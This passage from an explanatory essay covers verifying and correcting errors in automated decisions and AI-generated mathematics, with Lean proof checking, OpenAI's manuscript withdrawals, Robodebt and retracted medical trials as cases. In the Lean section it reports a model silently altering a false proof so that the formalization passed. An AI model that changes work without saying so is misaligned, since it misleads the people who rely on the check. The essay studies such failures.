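A unit test automates a planted case by running one part of a program on an input with a known answer. At the example agency, the test would pass if the rules returned an income of $900 for the claimant with the tax refund and fail if they returned $1,500, regardless of how a model assesses the code. Tests can also help check whether code matches the text. A model can write a test that counts the rows in a calculation, which would have caught the missing countries in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet. A person still has to check the expected answers, because tests can be wrong too, as some were in SWE-bench Verified.

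In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check an entire argument. A person or an AI model writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in Lean's language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The word "sorry" marks a missing step, so anyone can search for gaps. The kernel rejects an invalid step however convincing it sounds, so people can use proofs from an unreliable model.

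Lean can also reveal errors in papers written by people. *KAPPA* (2026) describes AI agents that translate the proofs in statistics papers into Lean. The developers tested the agents on the original versions of three published papers that journals had since corrected. The agents found every corrected error at the step identified in the correction. They also reported problems that the corrections do not mention, which the developers confirmed by hand. The full set of case studies covers only 42 results in seven papers, which the developers consider too few to estimate error rates.

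### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 percent of the main results had a proof checked in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

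OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

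Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found them in an internal audit, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts with finding the sign error. If OpenAI did find the errors itself within a day, it could probably have found them before the release.

The later article, from 29 November, still mentions only three withdrawals. Together with the revisions, that makes 17 manuscripts with known faults, or 2.4 percent. The overall error rate is unknown, because nobody has reported checking all the manuscripts or a random sample. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about results without Lean proofs.

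Experts may take a long time to review the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field and considered seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Checking a random sample of the results without Lean proofs would give a rough error rate sooner.

### A valid proof of something else

A Lean proof guarantees only the statement written in Lean, not the argument in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x + 1)(x − 1)². They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this based on the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When asked to write that argument in Lean, the model silently corrected the factors and produced a valid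 proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean code had passed might conclude that the original argument was sound.

They found a similar mismatch in the solution OpenAI announced in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. At one step, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code requires m + 5, which is a stronger assumption, so it does not establish the paper's version.

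GPT-6 Astra identified this discrepancy in under four minutes, but the researchers had already told it which part of the paper they suspected, so this is weak evidence that a model would find such a mismatch without being told where to look.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem holds, but the written proof still needs ordinary peer review.

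The consequences are worse if the Lean statement is wrong. For example, if a definition accidentally describes an object that cannot exist, Lean will accept any claim about all such objects. A statement can also be true but weaker than the announcement suggests. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post highly critical of the company, argues that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem excludes that form unless the proof also establishes further properties. Lean cannot settle this dispute because it can check only whether the theorem follows from its assumptions, not whether it answers the official question.

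People therefore have to read the statements and definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proofs. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) examined ten results that OpenAI had published with Lean proofs in August. The proofs were 379 times as long as the statements (20.6 megabytes compared with 55.6 kilobytes). But the statements used 218 specially written definitions, so only experts could judge them. Four weeks after publication, mathematicians were still disputing whether one statement meant what OpenAI claimed.

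Software can make this reading easier. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that links each assumption in the Lean code to the matching phrase in the paper, so the author can compare them without reading the Lean proof. In one of its developers' papers, the tool proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that the developers could not repair, though neither was a main result.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Bastounis et al., 2026) recommends writing down the claim in the author's words before translating it into Lean, including its assumptions and whether the Lean proof must follow the original argument. The AI may not change this text without a person's approval. An auditor later works out from the Lean code what it proves and compares that with the original claim. A person must then examine every difference, even if Lean has accepted the proof.

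## Correcting the error and everything that relied on it

By 1 November, when the example agency's head of claims accepts that the tax refund rule is wrong, the rule has produced 1,600 wrong refusals. Correcting them takes seven steps, and the agency makes a choice at each one.

| Step | Choice | What the example agency could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop or restrict the pipeline | All cases, or only those the fault can affect | Send the 250 monthly claims with a one-off payment to clerks |
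| 2. Preserve the records | Which records to exempt from routine deletion | Keep all logs since 1 February and version 18 of the rules |
| 3. Find the cause | How far back to trace it | Run a wrongly refused claim through versions 17 and 18 |
| 4. Run a look-back | All past outputs, or only those somebody has questioned | Run all 80,000 decisions since 1 March through the corrected rule |
| 5. Repair the outputs | Automatically, or only for people who apply | Pay the missing money with interest |
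| 6. Tell those who relied on them | Claimants only, or other institutions too | Write to the claimants and to the housing office that uses its income figures |
| 7. Restart | At full volume, or with a limit | Test the new rule on planted claims with one-off payments |

If programmers replace a rule before anyone has saved the old version, nobody may be able to tell when the fault began, as happened with the veterans' disability calculator. The look-back should compare amounts as well as refusals, because at a real agency a rule like this could also reduce payments to people who are approved.

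Offices can easily neglect the last step. Inspectors found similar faults in automated survivors' benefits months after officials had acknowledged them. HMRC restarted its Child Benefit checks with a limit of 50 new enquiries a week, which limited how many families a new mistake could affect.

### When stopping does more harm

Suppose the agency stops deciding claims for a month. It avoids 200 wrong refusals but delays all 10,000 decisions. Stopping is better only if

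200 × harm of a wrong refusal > 10,000 × harm of a month's delay

so a wrong refusal would have to be more than 50 times as harmful as the delay. For someone with no other income, a month without a decision is serious, and a complete stop is probably the wrong choice. Sending only the 250 claims with one-off payments to clerks avoids the same 200 refusals and takes about 63 hours of work, at 15 minutes each.

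The agency can do this only once it knows which claims the fault affects. Until then, clerks could check all 2,000 refusals each month, which would take 500 hours.

The case for pausing is stronger when a pipeline takes money from people. An office that pauses debt collection can usually collect the real debts later, but a family that has lost its rent money may not be able to undo the damage. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an Australian public inquiry, recommended that staff neither start nor continue recovery while a debt is under review or in dispute, unless a law expressly allows it. However, some real debts become harder to collect as they get older.

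### How averaging invents a debt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, a scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Recipients had reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) explains that the department spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period and compared the result with what the person had reported.

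Suppose a student receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the first half of the year and truthfully reports no income. She then finds a job, stops claiming the benefit and earns A$2,000 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

| Each fortnight on the benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
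|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | 500 − 0.5 × 900 = A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |
| Apparent debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The student owes nothing, but the calculation gives a debt of A$5,850. The arithmetic is correct, so a re-run would give the same figure.

Averaging is reliable if a person earns the same amount every fortnight. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* describes an analysis in which Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income. Many people also received benefits for only part of a year, like the student in the example.

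The department first asked recipients to explain the difference. If they did not give enough information, it treated the averaged figure as proof of a debt. It then took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

### Five years of warnings

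The first warning came in November 2014, before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received internal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to the Department of Human Services at the time.

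Human services officials knew of the legal problem by February 2015, when they told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed on 20 February that officials should develop it. By 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging. The Cabinet approved it, and the government forecast in the May budget that the package containing it would save A$1.7 billion over five years. According to SBS, the Department of Human Services asked for legal advice three times in 2015 but never asked whether averaging was lawful.

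The warnings from 2016 onward came from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the tribunal was not satisfied that the debts were accurate in 431 cases. Terry Carney, a long-serving tribunal member, repeatedly ruled that the debts were not legally enforceable. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that the department never appealed against such a ruling, although Carney said it usually appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake.

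In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, recommended that the department reassess the debts. The Royal Commission later found that public servants had tried to mislead and impede the Ombudsman's investigation, according to iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims*. In the commission's view, it was apparent by the beginning of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then.

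Another chance to correct the error came in May 2018, when the Department of Human Services referred a tribunal ruling against averaging to the Department of Social Services. Social services officials then sought outside legal advice, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, but the scheme continued for another 18 months.

### The court cases and the refunds

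Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, challenged the scheme in the Federal Court in 2019. One of its clients was Madeleine Masterton, a nurse with an alleged debt of about A$4,000. The department cancelled her debt and then argued that the case should not proceed because nothing was left to decide.

The government had taken a tax refund of about A$1,700 from a second client, Deanna Amato, to recover an alleged debt of A$2,754. The department later recalculated the debt at less than A$2. On 19 November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based only on averaging, and on 25 November it conceded to the court that Amato's debt was unlawful, according to Victoria Legal Aid. The court issued its orders two days later. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* reports that the government also conceded it had acted unlawfully by adding a 10 percent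 penalty and taking her refund.

If this concession counts as the acknowledgement, the error took about 52 months to surface. The first signal came eight months before the scheme started.

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund 470,000 debts. It had paid back A$224 million to more than 145,000 people by the end of July. In October 2022 a new government dropped the debts of another 197,000 people whose cases were still under review.

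Meanwhile, a class action had begun in November 2019. The Federal Court approved a A$112 million settlement in June 2021. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest, with legal costs included. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Two members of the class action used these documents to seek a new appeal, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to that possibility.

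The government agreed to a second settlement in 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. It is worth up to A$548.5 million:

- A$475 million in compensation, of which A$35 million goes to the company that funded the appeal;
- A$13.5 million in legal costs;
- A$60 million for running the payment scheme.

The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts total redress at about A$2.4 billion, but this includes about A$1 billion in debts that the government claimed but never collected. The refunds, the first settlement and the new compensation add up to about A$1.3 billion.

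The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice appeared to have changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) covers six people whom the Royal Commission had referred for investigation. It found serious corrupt conduct by two former officials and cleared the other four, including Morrison. The two findings about Morrison differ but are compatible, since a minister can fail to make an obvious enquiry without being dishonest.

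### Why correction took so long

Government lawyers had identified the fault before the first debt notice went out, so detection was not the main problem. Departments did not share legal advice with each other, which explains part of the delay in correcting the fault. It does not explain all of it, because human services officials themselves had told ministers that the law would need to change.

When the tribunal rejected a debt, the department could accept the result for that person and keep using averaging for everyone else. An appeal might have produced a court ruling on the method itself. Cancelling Masterton's debt also corrected one case and left the method in use. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the departments bring significant tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions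 on social security.

The department also had a financial reason not to look too closely. The budget relied on the savings, and the harder it was for people to prove their income, the more money the department could collect. A Senate committee called this a fundamental conflict of interest. The commission also found that the minister responsible for the department from 2016 had used the media in a way that discouraged criticism.

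The lack of a general ruling probably mattered most. The government conceded about nine months after Victoria Legal Aid announced its challenge, which raised essentially the same legal objection that the government's own lawyers had raised in 2014.

### Who should have to prove what

A look-back needs evidence of which past decisions were wrong, and someone has to supply it. Robodebt had put that burden on recipients, some of whom needed payslips from as long ago as 2010. The new settlement leaves them only part of it. People who paid money towards an unlawful debt can receive A$1,750 without proving any loss, unless a recalculation showed that they owed at least as much as they had paid. People covered by that exception, and people who never paid anything, must show that the debt caused them a loss to receive A$1,000. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which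 requires evidence but may bring a larger payment.

Everyone had to register to receive compensation. About 116,000 did, at most 27 percent of the 433,000 people who had received unlawful debts. One objector pointed out that many of those affected were vulnerable and had not needed to register for the first settlement. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

National Australia Bank has been repaying underpaid employees without asking them to apply. According to Sözcü's *14 yıl boyunca maaşları eksik yatıran dev banka 66 bin çalışanına rekor*, the bank reported the underpayments to the regulator in late 2019 and traced them back to 2012. It has almost finished repaying 65,999 current and former employees a total of A$169 million, including A$34 million in interest. If it cannot find someone, it will send their money to a government account for unclaimed funds. Automatic repayment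 has been slow, partly because the bank had kept poor records, but employees did not lose money by missing a deadline.

In general, the institution should bear the burden, because it caused the error and usually holds the records. But suppose the example agency has deleted its logs for March and April. It knows that about 400 of its 4,000 refusals in those months were wrong, but not which ones. If it paid everyone, about nine in ten payments would go to people it had rightly refused. It could reasonably write to all 4,000 and ask only for a bank statement showing a one-off payment.

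A repair can also cause new errors. Compensation may count as income and reduce a person's benefits, so the government decided to exempt the Robodebt payments from income tests and tax, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. But Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says recipients must still report changes in their bank balances and other assets. Gordon Legal, the law firm the court appointed to run the payment scheme, expects to make the fixed payments by March 2027 and start the individually assessed ones in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government conceded the error.

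### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

A retraction is a journal's notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. By the time a journal issues one, other calculations may already include the paper's results. A systematic review collects the studies on a question and often includes a meta-analysis, which combines their results into a weighted average. Suppose three equally large trials of a treatment find effects of +10, −1 and −2, for an average of about +2.3. If a journal retracts the first trial, the average falls to −1.5, and the treatment that seemed to help now seems to do slight harm.

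The VITALITY study, published as *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), began with 1,330 retracted randomized trials, 312 of which had contributed data to a total of 847 systematic reviews. The researchers recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses from these reviews without the retracted trials.

| Change after removing retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
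|---|---|
| Effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| Result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| Size of effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

Meta-analyses with few studies changed most often. In 5 percent of all the meta-analyses eligible for recalculation, every trial had been retracted.

These percentages probably overstate how often faulty trials misled reviewers. Removing sound trials would also change some results, because less data gives a less precise estimate. A p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a change in significance, even though the evidence is almost the same.

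The researchers then looked for guidelines that used the 68 most seriously affected reviews, in which at least one effect had changed direction and was statistically significant before the change, after it, or both. They found 157 guidelines and similar documents that used evidence from these reviews, though the advice in them was not necessarily wrong. For example, a 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery cited a review in which one comparison changed direction, but the guideline did not use that result. The same review had compared dizziness in patients taking droperidol, an anti-nausea drug, with dizziness in those taking a placebo, and all eight trials in that comparison were later retracted. The guideline described the safety of anti-nausea drugs as well established. That statement has now lost part of its support, although droperidol may still be safe.

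Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38 percent) appeared after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so the review teams could have found the notice before publication. The other 523 appeared before any of their trials had been retracted, so only a later correction could help their readers.

### How rarely the correction follows

Such corrections are rare. Avenell (2019) studied 12 trial reports affected by misconduct and examined in detail 68 reviews, guidelines and trials that had cited them by 2016, according to the summary quoted in *Does identification of misconduct in studies affect medical guidelines?*. The findings of 13 would probably have changed without the affected trials, but only one of the 68 appeared to have been reassessed by 2018. The researchers did not contact the authors, so they may have missed unpublished reassessments.

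Telling authors directly about an error may not be enough to get it corrected. When researchers alerted review authors that their systematic reviews cited retracted trials, 89 percent of the reviews were still uncorrected a year later. The authors may have moved on to other work, and a correction brings them little credit.

Failed replications attract even less attention than retractions, because the original paper usually carries no notice. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a finding that only about 3 percent of later citations of the original mention the failure. Some authors who didn't mention it may have known about it and had good reasons to trust the original, but their readers cannot tell.

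AI models can repeat retracted findings too. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o mini by asking it to assess 217 retracted or otherwise problematic articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. When asked about 61 claims from retracted articles, the model responded positively about two thirds of the time. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so these rates may not apply to newer models, especially those that search the web.

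Searching helps only if the search tool has up-to-date retraction data. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a test in which four AI research tools answered questions based on 21 retracted papers. Each tool cited between 5 and 18 of the papers without mentioning the retractions. One tool, Consensus, then added more sources of retraction data, and the number it cited fell from 18 to 5.

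### Finding everything that relied on an output

A look-back requires links between each output and the inputs and versions that produced it. An investigator follows these links backward to find the cause of one wrong decision, then forward from the faulty rule to find every other decision it affected. If the example agency stores the rule version in a searchable field, it can list all decisions made under version 18 in seconds. The agency also needs a record of who received each output, when it was sent, and what figures it contained. Without that record, the agency could repay all 1,600 claimants while the housing office kept charging some of them too much rent.

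Citations show which later papers refer to a study, but not how they used it. Xu and colleagues had to work through 82,398 citations of the retracted trials to find the 847 reviews that had included data from those trials. If reviews listed the trials behind each meta-analysis in a machine-readable form, a program could find the affected results immediately.

Part of such a system already exists. In January 2025 Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, added the Retraction Watch database to the data that any program can request from it. A journal can therefore check a manuscript's references automatically. A check before publication could have caught a retracted trial in at most 38 percent of the reviews in the VITALITY study. For the rest, journals would have to repeat the check regularly after publication.

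Software could also do some of the repair. Xu and colleagues reproduced 95 percent of the eligible meta-analyses from the published data, so a program with the data in a usable form could recalculate most of them whenever a journal retracted a trial. Editors could then start with the roughly one-fifth in which the effect changed direction or significance. They would still have to decide whether the change affected the review's conclusion, and tell the organizations whose guidelines used the review.

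An automatic alert cannot go out until a journal acts. In the VITALITY study, the median time from publication to retraction was 21 months. *Beyond retractions*, a commentary on the study, warns that formally retracted trials are only a small part of the flawed evidence.
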